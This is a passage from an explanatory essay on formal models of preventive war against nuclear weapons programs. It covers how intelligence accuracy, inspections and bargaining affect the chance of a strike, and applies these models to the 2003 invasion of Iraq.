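Bas and Coe describe a tradeoff. By waiting, the declining state puts off the losses of war and may learn that the program has made no progress, but it risks letting the target get the weapon. The longer the state goes without new information, the less attractive waiting becomes, and it may eventually attack without proof. Bas and Coe use k for the number of periods without new information that the state will tolerate. If waiting always remains better than attacking, k is infinite.

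The example above, with σ = 0.3, shows how k depends on the program and the weapon. The declining state keeps 0.65 of the pie once the target has the milder weapon and 0.55 once it has a stronger one.

| Program | Weapon | When the declining state attacks without proof | Chance that the target gets the weapon | Chance of an attack on a program still in stage one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to finish | Milder | After 14 silent periods, at a belief of 88% | 27% | Under 0.1% |
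| Hard to finish | Stronger | After 5, at 59% | 20% | 11% |
| Hard to start | Milder | Never | 59% | 0 |
| Hard to start | Stronger | After 3, at 16% | 20% | 55% |

With the milder weapon, the declining state never attacks the hard-to-start program without proof, because its belief that the program is close to a weapon never rises high enough. With the stronger weapon, it attacks after three silent periods, when it still thinks there is an 84 percent chance that the program is in stage one. More than half of all confrontations then end in an attack on a program that was not close to a weapon.

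Bas and Coe also derive an upper limit on the target's chance of success. Suppose the declining state attacks only on proof. Once the program has advanced, the target gets the weapon with probability λ in each period. If it fails, the declining state catches it with probability σ. One of these two things happens with probability λ + σ − λσ, so the target's overall chance of getting the weapon first is

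λ/(λ + σ − λσ).

For the hard-to-finish program this is 0.1/0.37, or 27 percent, and for the hard-to-start program it is 59 percent. Attacks without proof can only lower the target's chance. The formula omits ε because a slow first stage delays the race between the target's engineers and the declining state's spies without changing either side's chance of winning.

### How chance produces different outcomes

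In 1,000 hypothetical confrontations with the hard-to-finish program, the stronger weapon and identical numbers, the two governments reason the same way each time and only their luck differs. The target gets the weapon in 195 of them. In 527, the declining state catches the program in stage two and attacks. In the other 278, it attacks after five silent periods, and 114 of these attacks hit a program that is still in stage one.

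In some of the 195 successes, the target passes both stages before the declining state has any reason to worry, which Bas and Coe call surprise proliferation. The chance of this happening in the first period is 2 percent. The declining state was right to wait, given what it knew, but it still faces an armed rival. Coe suggests that the Soviet program of 1945 to 1949 fits this pattern.

Crises can also rise and fade repeatedly without either government changing its aims. In this example, the declining state's belief that the program has reached stage two climbs from 18 percent after one silent period to 32, 43 and 52 percent after two, three and four. If it then learns that the program is still in stage one, its belief falls to zero and the count starts again. A little over half of these silent spells end with such a reassurance, and about a quarter of confrontations include at least two reassurances.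 Coe sees this pattern in Iraq in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found that the suspected programs remained rudimentary.

When the declining state attacks a program that is still in stage one, Bas and Coe call the war mistaken. They use the word in a weaker sense than Debs and Monteiro do. The target was building the weapon, but the declining state could have waited longer. It may regret the war when it discovers this, even though attacking was its best choice at the time.

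The model exaggerates how suddenly a crisis can end because it assumes that a single observation reveals which stage the program has reached. Coe notes that if intelligence could wrongly report stage one, such a report would reduce the declining state's suspicion without removing it. If intelligence could wrongly report stage two, the declining state might need several reports of it before attacking. In either case, he expects more attacks on programs that were not close to success.

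The target in the model also cannot show how little progress it has made. A real government whose program was still in stage one could invite inspectors before its rival attacked. But if governments with slow programs did this regularly, refusing inspectors would become evidence of progress.

Bas and Coe conclude that chance explains much of the difference between confrontations, and they report that the historical record is consistent with this. If they are right, a single case is weak evidence of whether the states involved judged the danger well, because a government that waited and was surprised may have chosen as carefully as one that waited and caught its rival in time.

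### Why a faster program may be less likely to succeed

The declining state waits less when it expects a program to move quickly. Suppose the hard-to-finish program becomes twice as likely to produce a weapon in each period of stage two (λ rises from 0.1 to 0.2). With the stronger weapon, the declining state now attacks after one silent period instead of five. The target's chance of getting the weapon falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent, and the chance of war rises from 80 percent to 95 percent. The chance of an attack on a program still in stage one rises from 11 percent to 74 percent.

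A small improvement in the program can help the target. Because the declining state decides only once per period, a slightly higher λ may not change how long it waits, so the target gets the same number of attempts with better odds. Bas and Coe find in simulations that larger increases in ε or λ usually make the declining state attack so much sooner that the target's chance of success falls. The main exception is a program whose first stage is hard to pass, with ε low and λ close to it. A higher λ can then make the declining state wait longer, because it becomes more confident that an advanced program would already have produced a weapon.

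The declining state attacks sooner if the shift in power grows enough or the cost of war falls enough. War also becomes more likely, as do attacks on programs in stage one.

Outside help with a weapons program can therefore hurt the state that receives it. Conversely, Bas and Coe conclude that policies that slow a program, such as export controls, may make the target more likely to get the weapon. The declining state can still benefit from slowing the program. In the example, its average payoff per period is about 0.874 against the slower program and 0.855 against the faster one. The slower rival gets the weapon more often, but the declining state avoids or postpones many wars. Judging the policy only by how many rivals get the weapon would miss this benefit.

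### When can the two states make a deal?

So far the target has had no reason to stop building. Suppose the declining state offers a deal, as in Debs and Monteiro's longer game, rewarding the target for not building and threatening to attack if it cheats. The declining state now needs to know whether the target is building at all. Let τ be the chance that it detects building in a given period.

Suppose the declining state knows that the program is in stage two. Coe shows that a deal is possible only if two conditions hold. First, the declining state must be willing to attack if there is no deal. Second, the threat has to outweigh the temptation to cheat:

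(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × C ≥ λ × D.

The left side is the most the target can lose by cheating. War would destroy C, so C is also the most the declining state can concede to avoid it. The target loses this concession if its work succeeds or the declining state detects it, which happens with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). The right side is the bargaining power the target expects to gain from one period of cheating.

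With the milder weapon, a deal over the hard-to-finish program requires a detection chance of only 15 percent per period. A deal over the hard-to-start program, which is much more dangerous once it has reached stage two, requires 57 percent with the milder weapon and 86 percent with the stronger one. Such a deal can also require substantial concessions. With the milder weapon and τ = 0.8, the target with the hard-to-start program would want at least 12 percent of the pie in every period, and the declining state would give up at most 15 percent.

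The first condition is less obvious. If the declining state would rather tolerate the program than attack it, a deal saves neither side anything, because the program costs nothing and there would be no war to avoid. The declining state would lose whatever the target gained from the deal. Both sides may prefer some deal to war, but the declining state does better by letting the target build. A threat of war can therefore make a peaceful agreement possible, and a government that rules out war may lose the chance to reach one.

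This result depends on the program costing nothing. If building is costly, as in Spaniel's (2019) repeated game, a deal saves that cost, so the two states have something to share even when neither state would fight. Coe reports that adding a cost to his model makes a deal easier to enforce but makes war more likely when there is no deal.

### How the hope of a better deal undoes an early one

Suppose the two states try to make a deal while the program is still in stage one. If the declining state catches the target cheating, it goes back to watching and attacks when it has proof or loses patience. This threat is weaker than an immediate attack because the target may get the weapon first.

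A more serious problem arises if a deal would also be possible in stage two. If the target cheats and advances until the declining state is ready to attack, both states would prefer a new deal to war, so the declining state has a reason not to carry out its threat. A target that expects this can cheat on the early deal to get the later one. The declining state can foresee this too, so the early deal collapses. Coe concludes that some states may start programs partly to get a larger payment for stopping them.

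The later deal does not unravel in the same way. If the declining state responded to cheating by starting that deal again, the target would have strong reason to cheat again, so the declining state has more reason to attack. Coe suggests that the declining state might also be able to enforce an early deal if several other states are considering programs, because forgiving one cheater would weaken its agreements with all of them. He does not work out when this concern would be strong enough to justify a war.

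In a later paper, *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that states are more likely to reach deals when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success than in between. The declining state backs an early deal with only a threat of sanctions. It backs a late deal with a threat of immediate conflict, but still has to offer more generous terms. Bas and Coe report that the history of deals over nuclear programs supports these predictions. A government's willingness to make large concessions to stop an advanced program may therefore lead the target to refuse a less generous deal while the program is small.

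### Does the same logic apply to other weapons?

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, apply similar reasoning to any new military technology that spreads from one state to another. In their model, each state has some chance of acquiring the technology in every period, and neither can choose to stop trying. If one state already has it, the condition for a preventive war has the same form as the condition for attacking a program in stage two. The shift in power must be larger than the losses from war and likely to come soon.

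If a rival's chance of acquiring the technology grows over time, the declining state, which already has it, may wait until the rival seems close. The rival then has a reason to hide how far it has got, even when everyone knows it is trying. If the declining state could see everything, it could attack just before the rival succeeded. With no information, it would have to spread its estimate of the date over many years, and the danger might never seem urgent enough to justify a war. In Debs and Monteiro's two-period game, by contrast, secrecy has no further use once the declining state has discovered the program.

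Bas and Coe use this to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In the late 1940s, American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, and it came in 1949. Officials who thought they had years left had a reason to postpone a war and the military buildup needed to fight one. Some historians instead emphasize the heavy material burden of such a war or moral objections to it. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot settle which explanation is right, because a government would hold back whether it thought it had time or thought the burden of war was too great.

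Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand as an example of states that did not wait. European ships brought muskets to the northern Maori tribes first, and these tribes attacked others that had none. By some estimates, the wars reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected their rivals to get muskets soon and would lose little by fighting before then. Their evidence fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the tribes simply used a new advantage to seize land and captives.

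Bas and Coe also find that war can break out before either side has the new weapon. If either of two states might get it first and would then attack the other to protect its monopoly, a state that expects to come second may prefer to fight now. This supports Levy's view that the fear of a later war strengthens the preventive motive. That fear is absent from Fearon's model, where power shifts in only one direction and the rising state has no reason to attack. Bas and Coe offer the Six-Day War of 1967 as a possible example, since both Israel and Egypt had nuclear programs, but historians dispute how much those programs contributed to it.

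A preventive war requires both states to have a fairly clear idea of what the weapon will do. Most new technologies change the balance of power only a little, so states that do not know what is coming next have little reason to fight over it. The danger of war is greater once someone else has shown what the technology can do, as the Europeans did with firearms and the United States did with the atomic bomb.

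## Does better intelligence make a strike less likely?

Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out false alarms. When intelligence can give false alarms as well as miss real programs, the effect of better intelligence on the chance of a strike depends on which error becomes less common and on how the target responds.

### When is an alarm enough?

In the opening section's example, intercepting a message (an alarm) raised the analysts' estimate of the probability that the rival had a program from 20 percent to 67 percent, and hearing nothing (an all-clear) lowered it to about 5 percent. The alarm went off for 80 percent of real programs (the hit rate), and the false-alarm rate was 10 percent.

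The declining state strikes when its belief exceeds C/E, the cost of striking divided by the loss from a successful program. With C = 0.2 and E = 0.4, this threshold is 50 percent, so the state attacks after an alarm, which raises its belief to 67 percent, and holds back after an all-clear, which lowers it to 5 percent. If E were 0.25, the threshold would be 80 percent and the state would not attack even after an alarm. If C were 0.01 and E were still 0.4, the threshold would be 2.5 percent and the state would attack even after an all-clear. Intelligence affects its choice only when the threshold lies between 5 and 67 percent.

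The same alarm can justify an attack on one country and not on another, depending on the analysts' estimate before the alarm. If they had started at 10 percent, the alarm would have raised their estimate only to 47 percent, just below the threshold for an attack.

Suppose for now that targets arm at a fixed rate. Of 1,000 countries, 200 have a program, and 160 of these set off an alarm. Another 80 of the 800 countries without a program also set one off. The declining state strikes all 240 countries, so a third of its strikes are mistaken. Halving the false-alarm rate cuts the total to 200 strikes, 40 of them mistaken. Raising the hit rate from 80 to 90 percent instead increases the total to 260. Better intelligence can thus produce more strikes or fewer, even before targets react to it.

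### Letting inspectors in

A target that has built nothing can try to prove it. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a game in which the target can allow an inspection.

1. The target secretly builds a bomb or does not. If it does not, it may open its facilities, which proves that it has no bomb and ends the game in peace.
2. If the target refuses inspectors, the declining state gets an alarm or an all-clear. Each is correct with probability α, the accuracy of its intelligence, which both sides know.
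3. The declining state attacks or holds back. An attack always destroys the bomb if there is one.

Opening up to inspectors may make a leader lose face at home or look weak to neighbors, and only the target knows how much harm this would do. If the harm would be worse than being bombed, the target may refuse inspectors even without a weapons program, so a refusal does not prove that it has one. If the harm would be small, the target would rather open up than be attacked. The paper's example of a leader who faced great harm is Saddam Hussein. Its example of one who faced little net harm is Bashar al-Assad, who gave up Syria's chemical weapons under threat.

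Their worked example uses these payoffs.

| | Declining state attacks | Declining state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds | target 0, declining state 0.7 | target 1, declining state 0 |
| Target does not build and refuses inspectors | target 0.1, declining state 0.2 | target 0.15, declining state 1 |
| Target does not build and opens up | no attack | target 0.15 minus its cost of inspection, declining state 1 |

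This target has a strong incentive to get the bomb, since peace without one is worth only 0.15 to it. Opening up reduces a low-cost target's payoff by 0.015 and a high-cost target's by more than 0.05. Ninety percent of targets are high-cost.

Striking an unarmed target lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.8, from 1 to 0.2, while striking an armed one raises it by 0.7. The state should attack when it believes the probability that the target is armed is above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53 percent. The rule C/E is the special case in which the penalty for striking is the same whether or not the target is armed.

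### How a correct all-clear can precede an attack

If intelligence had an accuracy of 0.8 and the declining state attacked after every alarm and never after an all-clear, a target that built would escape with probability 0.2, so building would be worth 0.2. Staying unarmed and refusing inspectors would be worth only 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14, so every high-cost target would build. The declining state would then want to attack after an all-clear too.

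In equilibrium, the declining state attacks after every alarm and after 37.5 percent of all-clears. A target that refuses inspectors then gets a payoff of 0.125 whether it builds or stays unarmed. High-cost targets build with probability 0.82, which puts the declining state's belief after an all-clear at 53 percent, the point at which it is indifferent between attacking and waiting.

A low-cost target admits the inspectors because it gets 0.135 by doing so and 0.125 otherwise. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of target behave differently, which reveals their type.

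In 1,000 confrontations, 100 targets admit inspectors and 900 refuse. Of the 900, about 738 build a bomb and 162 do not. The declining state attacks 727 targets, 81 of which have no bomb. In about 48 of these 81 mistaken strikes, intelligence had correctly reported that there was no bomb. The declining state attacks anyway because most targets that refuse inspectors are building, and one report is not enough to overcome that suspicion.

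### What happens as accuracy rises

The formulas in the paper give the following results per 1,000 confrontations, with everything but accuracy unchanged.

| Accuracy (α) | Targets that admit inspectors | Targets that build | Strikes | Strikes on unarmed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 568 | 785 | 278 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 738 | 727 | 81 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 866 | 773 | 28 |
| 0.87 | 0 | 146 | 234 | 109 |
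| 0.95 | 0 | 57 | 91 | 42 |

The largest change comes at an accuracy of about 0.857, according to the paper's formula, although the paper prints 0.818. At that accuracy, a target that refuses inspectors finds building and not building equally attractive if it is attacked after every alarm and never otherwise.

When intelligence is less than 0.857 accurate, the target gains from building unless the declining state sometimes attacks even after an all-clear. Poor intelligence therefore makes the declining state more aggressive. Because it cannot rely on catching a builder, it has to make refusing inspectors dangerous. At an accuracy of 0.6, it attacks 84 percent of the unarmed targets that refuse them.

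When the intelligence is more than 0.857 accurate, attacking after every alarm would be more than enough to deter building. But if nobody built, every alarm would be false, and the declining state would stop attacking. So it attacks after most alarms, and a few targets build. They build just often enough that an alarm is correct 53 percent of the time, so the other 47 percent of strikes are mistaken. Better intelligence makes strikes rarer, but the mistaken share is the same at an accuracy of 0.87 as at 0.99, because targets build less often as the intelligence improves.

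The table also shows that low-cost targets refuse inspectors once accuracy passes about 0.84. They had admitted inspectors only to avoid an attack, and better intelligence makes an attack on an unarmed target less likely, so admitting them is no longer worth 0.015. Both types then refuse, so refusal no longer reveals a target's type (a semi-pooling equilibrium). Because some low-cost targets build, the chance of a strike rises at this point from about 71 to 78 percent.

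Jelnov and colleagues conclude that better intelligence benefits both states, and that a target might even want to leak information to its rival. The target gains, unlike in Debs and Monteiro's game, because it prefers peace to an attack when it is unarmed. In the example, though, the declining state's average payoff falls from about 0.67 to 0.63 when low-cost targets stop opening up, then recovers once accuracy passes 0.857.

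Whether the declining state strikes after an all-clear depends largely on how badly the target wants the bomb. If the target values being unarmed and at peace at 0.7 and being unarmed and bombed at 0.4, the declining state never attacks after an all-clear, however weak its intelligence. Strikes after correct all-clears occur when the target finds its present position almost intolerable.

The sudden change at 0.857, like the one in Debs and Monteiro's model, is probably an artifact of using one set of known payoffs. The model here also assumes that inspections settle the question completely and that the target cannot tamper with the intelligence.

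### A target that wants to be attacked

The models so far assume that an unarmed target prefers not to be attacked. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, drop that assumption for some targets. A Deterrer wants to avoid an attack, but a Provocateur that has no bomb wants to be attacked, because the world would blame the attacker. A militant group might use a misguided strike to recruit fighters. A government under sanctions might win support for having them lifted, and its enemy might hesitate to strike again.

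This motive makes sense only if the leaders expect to survive. The strikes assumed here are pinpoint attacks on weapons facilities, not invasions, so the idea applies much better to a raid on a reactor than to a war to overthrow a government.

A Provocateur never opens its facilities, since that would rule out the attack it wants. A Deterrer in this model never stays unarmed with its facilities closed, because it loses nothing further by opening them. If the declining state knew it faced a Deterrer, the Deterrer would open its facilities and there would be peace. If the declining state knew it faced a Provocateur, the game would look much like the inspection model, with a similar threshold and similar bluffing, except that the Provocateur would do worse as intelligence improved, because it wants its rival to make mistakes.

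In the paper's example, the chance that an encounter with a known Provocateur ends in a mistaken strike is 0.2 at an accuracy of 0.75, 0.136 at 0.8 and 0.09 at 0.9. The same formulas give only 0.02 at 0.89, so the chance rises sharply between 0.89 and 0.9. This happens because, at a threshold of about 0.895, the share of cases in which the Provocateur builds drops from 84 percent to 7 percent. Many more Provocateurs are then unarmed and could be struck by mistake after a false alarm.

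The hardest case is when the declining state does not know which type it faces and thinks a Provocateur unlikely. Suppose 14 percent of targets are Provocateurs, intelligence accuracy is 0.9, and Deterrers get so little from being unarmed (0.05) that nearly all of them build. Out of 1,000 confrontations, about 840 Deterrers build and 20 open up to inspectors. All 140 Provocateurs stay unarmed, refuse inspectors and wait. Because most targets that refuse inspectors have a bomb, the declining state attacks after every alarm and after half of the all-clears. It hits 77 unarmed Provocateurs, including 63 that its intelligence had correctly reported as having no bomb.

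Jelnov and colleagues stress that a strike can follow an all-clear however accurate the intelligence is. That is true only if the other numbers change along with the accuracy. If 14 percent of targets are Provocateurs, strikes after an all-clear stop once accuracy passes about 0.902. At an accuracy of 0.99, such strikes can occur only if fewer than 1.5 percent of targets are Provocateurs and Deterrers value being unarmed at less than 0.01.

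Provocateurs also affect how Deterrers behave. If the declining state thinks a Provocateur is very likely (more than about 93 percent in the same example), it becomes cautious, because it suspects that an alarm is false and that its rival is hoping for a mistake. Every Deterrer then exploits that caution by building.

### Why the models disagree

The models in this and the previous two sections give different answers to the question of what better intelligence does.

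| As intelligence improves | Debs and Monteiro | Jelnov and colleagues, inspection model | Bas and Coe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed | Missed programs | Missed programs and false alarms | No news, but never false news |
| Odds of war | Fall slightly, then drop to zero | Fall overall, with one rise | Can rise |
| Odds that the target arms | Rise, then drop to zero | Rise, then drop sharply and keep falling | No change, since it always builds |
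| Share of strikes that are mistaken | Falls | Falls, then jumps and stays constant | Falls in the example below |
| Risk to an unarmed or unadvanced target | Falls | Falls, if it refuses inspectors | Falls in the example below |

In Bas and Coe's model, the target always builds unless the two states make a deal, so with better intelligence the declining state catches more programs but deters none. Suppose the chance of learning the stage of their hard-to-finish program with the stronger weapon rises from 0.3 to 0.5 per period, and the declining state still waits five periods without intelligence before attacking. The probability of war then rises from 80 to 83 percent, while the chance of an attack on a program still in stage one falls from 11 to 3 percent. If the declining state learned the stage in every period, the probability of war would be 90 percent, because only a program that produced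 a weapon as soon as it advanced past stage one would escape attack.

Whether better intelligence prevents war depends first on whether the target would give up its program if it expected to be caught. In the models of Debs and Monteiro and of Jelnov and colleagues, a target that is caught ends up worse off than if it had never started a program, but in Bas and Coe's model it does not.

The share of strikes that are mistaken depends on the kind of error spies make. If they sometimes miss programs but never raise false alarms, better detection makes finding no evidence of a program more reassuring, so a smaller share of strikes are mistaken. If false alarms are possible, an alarm can also lead to a mistaken strike. As rivals build less often, a larger share of alarms are false, which cancels out the improvement in intelligence.

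In all of these cases, better intelligence makes a government less likely to attack a rival that refuses inspection but has no program or is still far from success. The models differ, however, on whether better intelligence makes war less likely overall, and on whether it makes a government that does strike more likely to be right.

The answer could change again if a finished bomb protected its owner. In the inspection model of Jelnov and colleagues, a strike destroys any bomb that exists, so a bomb gives no protection once the attacker has decided to act. They contrast their work with a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which a possible bomb deters some attackers. Ambiguity can then protect a weak state that has built nothing, so greater ambiguity makes building less likely.

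All of these models also assume that the declining state knows how good its intelligence is, which seems optimistic. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overconfident in the same ways as the general public, though two minutes of training improved their judgments significantly. Suppose a government believes that its service has the 80 percent hit rate and 10 percent false-alarm rate from the start of this section, when the true rates are 60 and 30 percent. An alarm should raise its estimate from 20 percent to 33 percent, but the government will raise it to 67 percent and attack.

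### How accurate have nuclear estimates been?

The accuracy of real intelligence estimates is hard to reduce to a single rate. Smith, writing from inside the CIA in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, said that trainees always asked for the estimators' score and that his answer was unsatisfactory. Published reviews of nuclear estimates do give scores, but the scores differ from one review to another.

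Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied sixteen of the twenty-five states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. The abstract of *Misunderestimation* (2006), the conference paper that preceded their 2014 article, reports that the United States overestimated programs much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It attributes this mainly to policy, with smaller contributions from culture, organizations and institutions. *Weapons grade*, Koch's profile of Montgomery, counts nine overestimates in sixteen countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

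Alexander Bollfrass, working from archives in several countries, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In an article for Good Authority, he calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. He also finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

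The findings probably differ partly because the studies counted different things. Montgomery and Mount judged how well US intelligence had assessed each country suspected of seeking the bomb, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates. If a service correctly reports every few years that a country is not building a bomb, Bollfrass would count each report as a success, but the country would add little or nothing to Montgomery and Mount's set of cases.

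Neither count gives the separate hit and false-alarm rates that the models need. A list of countries that tried to build a bomb cannot show how often an intelligence service accuses countries that did not. An overall success rate combines the two rates, and even when it is high, most alarms can be false. If only 5 percent of the countries a service watched had programs, and it was right about 90 percent of those with programs and 90 percent of those without, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

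*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a more detailed study by Bollfrass, compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s through the 1980s. Clear overestimates were a minority. The services usually described existing capabilities accurately but had much more trouble judging what a government intended to do with them.

American intelligence made errors in both directions about India. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, analysts thought India was more likely than not to decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years and could have about a dozen by 1970. India did not have such an arsenal for another two decades. The intelligence services then failed to warn of India's nuclear test in May 1974. They had assumed that India would not break its promises about foreign reactors by using material from them in an explosion. An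 American review later found that analysts had given little attention to the few reports that pointed to a test.

American and British intelligence agencies missed a nuclear facility in Argentina but were mostly right about the country's weapons intentions. From 1978 Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu, and their assessments did not mention it before Argentina announced it in 1983. The CIA later claimed to have known of it since 1981. A former Argentine official said that when an American attaché asked to inspect the site, the Argentines fooled him by camouflaging everything before he came. Yet Argentina probably never meant to build a bomb, and the analysts had seen little sign that it did. If they had discovered the plant, they might have wrongly concluded that Argentina was seeking a weapon.

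In the models, a state either chooses to build a weapon or does not, and a signal about that choice can be right or wrong. But India kept the option of a bomb open for years without deciding to build one, so during that time spies had no decision to discover. Bollfrass found that more information about intentions did not reliably improve estimates. If he is right, a government that spends more on intelligence may learn more about how far a program has advanced, as in Bas and Coe's model, than about whether the program is meant to produce a weapon.

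Inspections did help. Intelligence services used reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear sites, and Bollfrass found that stricter inspections tended to go with better estimates. Analysts also learned from which restrictions a government refused. But Argentina refused most restrictions out of nationalism, which made it look more dangerous than it was. It resembled the high-cost target in the inspection model, which refuses inspections even when it has no bomb.

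Montgomery and Mount's emphasis on policy points to a separate problem with the models, which assume that intelligence errors do not depend on what the government wants. If officials who favor a strike can influence the estimate, an alarm is weaker evidence than they think, and hiring more analysts will not necessarily help.

An intelligence service can also predict a program's direction correctly but misjudge its speed. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides* reports that American agencies correctly projected the broad course of North Korea's program for decades but did not foresee its rapid progress over several months, when it tested what analysts came to believe was a hydrogen bomb. Such an error is enough to make a state miss its chance if it is trying to strike just before its rival succeeds, as in Bas and Coe's model. Bollfrass considers such underestimates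 typical of the historical record and the American overestimate of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception.

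## Why was Iraq attacked in 2003 when it had no nuclear program?

The overestimate became official in October 2002, when US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials. In the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They expected a bomb between 2007 and 2009 if Iraq had to make its own nuclear material, or within a year if it got the material abroad. They admitted that they lacked specific information about many key parts of the programs and blamed Iraqi concealment for the gaps. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it saw no compelling case that Iraq was making an integrated effort to build a bomb.

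The public version of the US intelligence estimate was more confident than the classified one. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, while the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words the public version left out, including the admission about missing information. The US Senate's intelligence committee compared the two texts in the chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* of its 2004 report on prewar intelligence. It found that the key judgments were almost identical in substance but that the public ones lacked many of the caveats.

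American suspicion of Iraq predated the Bush administration. In another chapter, *Intelligence Community Analysis of Iraq's Nuclear Program*, the committee lists earlier assessments from October 1998 and December 2000, the second titled *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities*. The judgment that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program came later and relied heavily on Iraqi purchases of aluminum tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges, but the Energy Department's experts disagreed. The committee concluded that the intelligence did not support the judgment that Iraq had restarted the program.

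United Nations inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that after three months of inspections his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that Iraq was cooperating more actively but that he needed some months to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterward, reported that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that it had found no concerted effort to restart it. It also concluded that he meant to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

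### A cheap war against an uncertain threat

Debs and Monteiro use the invasion to illustrate their model. They argue that the United States feared the power a nuclear weapon would give Iraq, could not be sure that Iraq was not building one, and expected to lose little by going to war.

In a speech in August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said that a nuclear-armed Saddam could be expected to seek domination of the Middle East, take control of much of the world's energy and subject the United States to nuclear blackmail. The declining state in Fearon's model has a similar fear of the peace it will have to accept. War looked easy because American forces had routed the Iraqi army in 1991, and Iraq had grown weaker since.

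The threshold for an attack is again a belief of C/E, where C is the cost of war and E is the effect of militarization. Officials who put C at 0.02 and E at 0.4 would attack once they were more than 5 percent sure of a program. Cheney's "one percent doctrine" held that the government should treat even a tiny chance that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon as a certainty. As a literal threshold, 1 percent is lower still and means that the feared loss is a hundred times the cost of the war.

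With a threshold that low, Iraq could hardly clear itself. Even if spies found no nuclear program, they might have missed one, and Iraq had hidden a large one from inspectors before 1991.

North Korea was a stronger suspect than Iraq. American analysts thought it might already have one or two bombs, and it expelled inspectors in December 2002. But a war would have been very costly, because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. If C is 0.5 and E is 0.4, the declining state does not attack even when it has proof of a program. An attack would also have prevented less if North Korea was already armed. On this view, the United States attacked Iraq, despite the weaker evidence against it, because Iraq was easier to defeat.

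David Lake accepts that bargaining theory identifies important obstacles to a settlement, but he doubts that it can explain this war without considering leaders' mistakes. In a 2010 study of the war, he argued that American leaders gave little weight to the cost of governing Iraq after victory, and that leaders on both sides held on to beliefs despite contrary evidence. He called for a behavioral theory of war that would explain such errors.

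Part of this criticism is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's account. A government that badly underestimates C still follows the rule, though their model does not explain where the government's estimate comes from. Lake's point about evidence is harder to reconcile with the model, in which states revise their beliefs correctly after every signal. The model therefore cannot explain a government that refuses to revise its beliefs.

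### The cost of keeping Iraq weak

In his dissertation, Coe agrees that Iraq could not commit itself to staying unarmed, but he argues that this was not enough to cause a war because the United States had been managing the problem through containment since 1991. The United States kept troops nearby, enforced economic sanctions and no-fly zones, and sometimes bombed Iraq to make it admit inspectors.

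In Coe's model, the United States decides in each period whether to contain Iraq, and then either attacks or offers it a share of the issues in dispute. If Iraq accepts, it can try to build a bomb. Containment lowers Iraq's chance of success, makes its efforts easier to detect and makes any later war easier to win. But containment burdens both countries in every period, whereas a war settles the matter permanently.

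He then makes four assumptions about the real situation. Without containment, Iraq would work on a bomb and put off any confrontation until it had one. The United States would rather fight than let that happen. Iraq would cheat on any agreement that containment did not enforce. Containment would work so well that Iraq would do no better under it than by going to war.

The third assumption depends on how hard it was to detect work on a bomb. Suppose that in each period an uncontained Iraq had a 30 percent chance of finishing a bomb and the United States had a 10 percent chance of noticing the work. The United States would then have only a 7 percent chance of catching Iraq before it got the bomb, so to deter Iraq, the punishment would have to hurt it more than four times as much as the bomb would help it. Coe points out that Iraq came close to a bomb before 1991 without intelligence agencies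 noticing, and that inspectors learned of major parts of its weapons programs only when the man in charge of them defected after a family quarrel.

Under these assumptions, the United States chooses containment or war, whichever destroys less. If it discounts the future by 5 percent a year, containment at $20 billion a year costs as much as a single loss of $400 billion, so a war expected to cost $300 billion would be cheaper than containment and one expected to cost $500 billion would not. War can therefore leave the two countries jointly better off than containment would, which is impossible in Fearon's model because peace there costs nothing.

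Coe argues that the cost of containment rose through the 1990s as the expected cost of war fell. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis and became unpopular abroad. Iraq rewarded France, Russia and China with oil contracts, and they increasingly opposed enforcement. Iraq's neighbors smuggled openly. The Bush administration twice failed to get tighter "smart sanctions" through the Security Council. Meanwhile the Iraqi army decayed, and American forces became better at precision bombing.

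Coe acknowledges that the available figures prove little. One set of estimates, using only what people knew before the war, puts the cost of containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and the cost of war at $100 billion to $870 billion. The economist William Nordhaus, writing in 2002, estimated that war would cost $100 billion to $2 trillion. These ranges overlap so much that a reasonable official could have thought either policy cheaper, and they leave out diplomatic and political damage. Coe concludes that the beliefs of the people in power decided the choice between war and containment.

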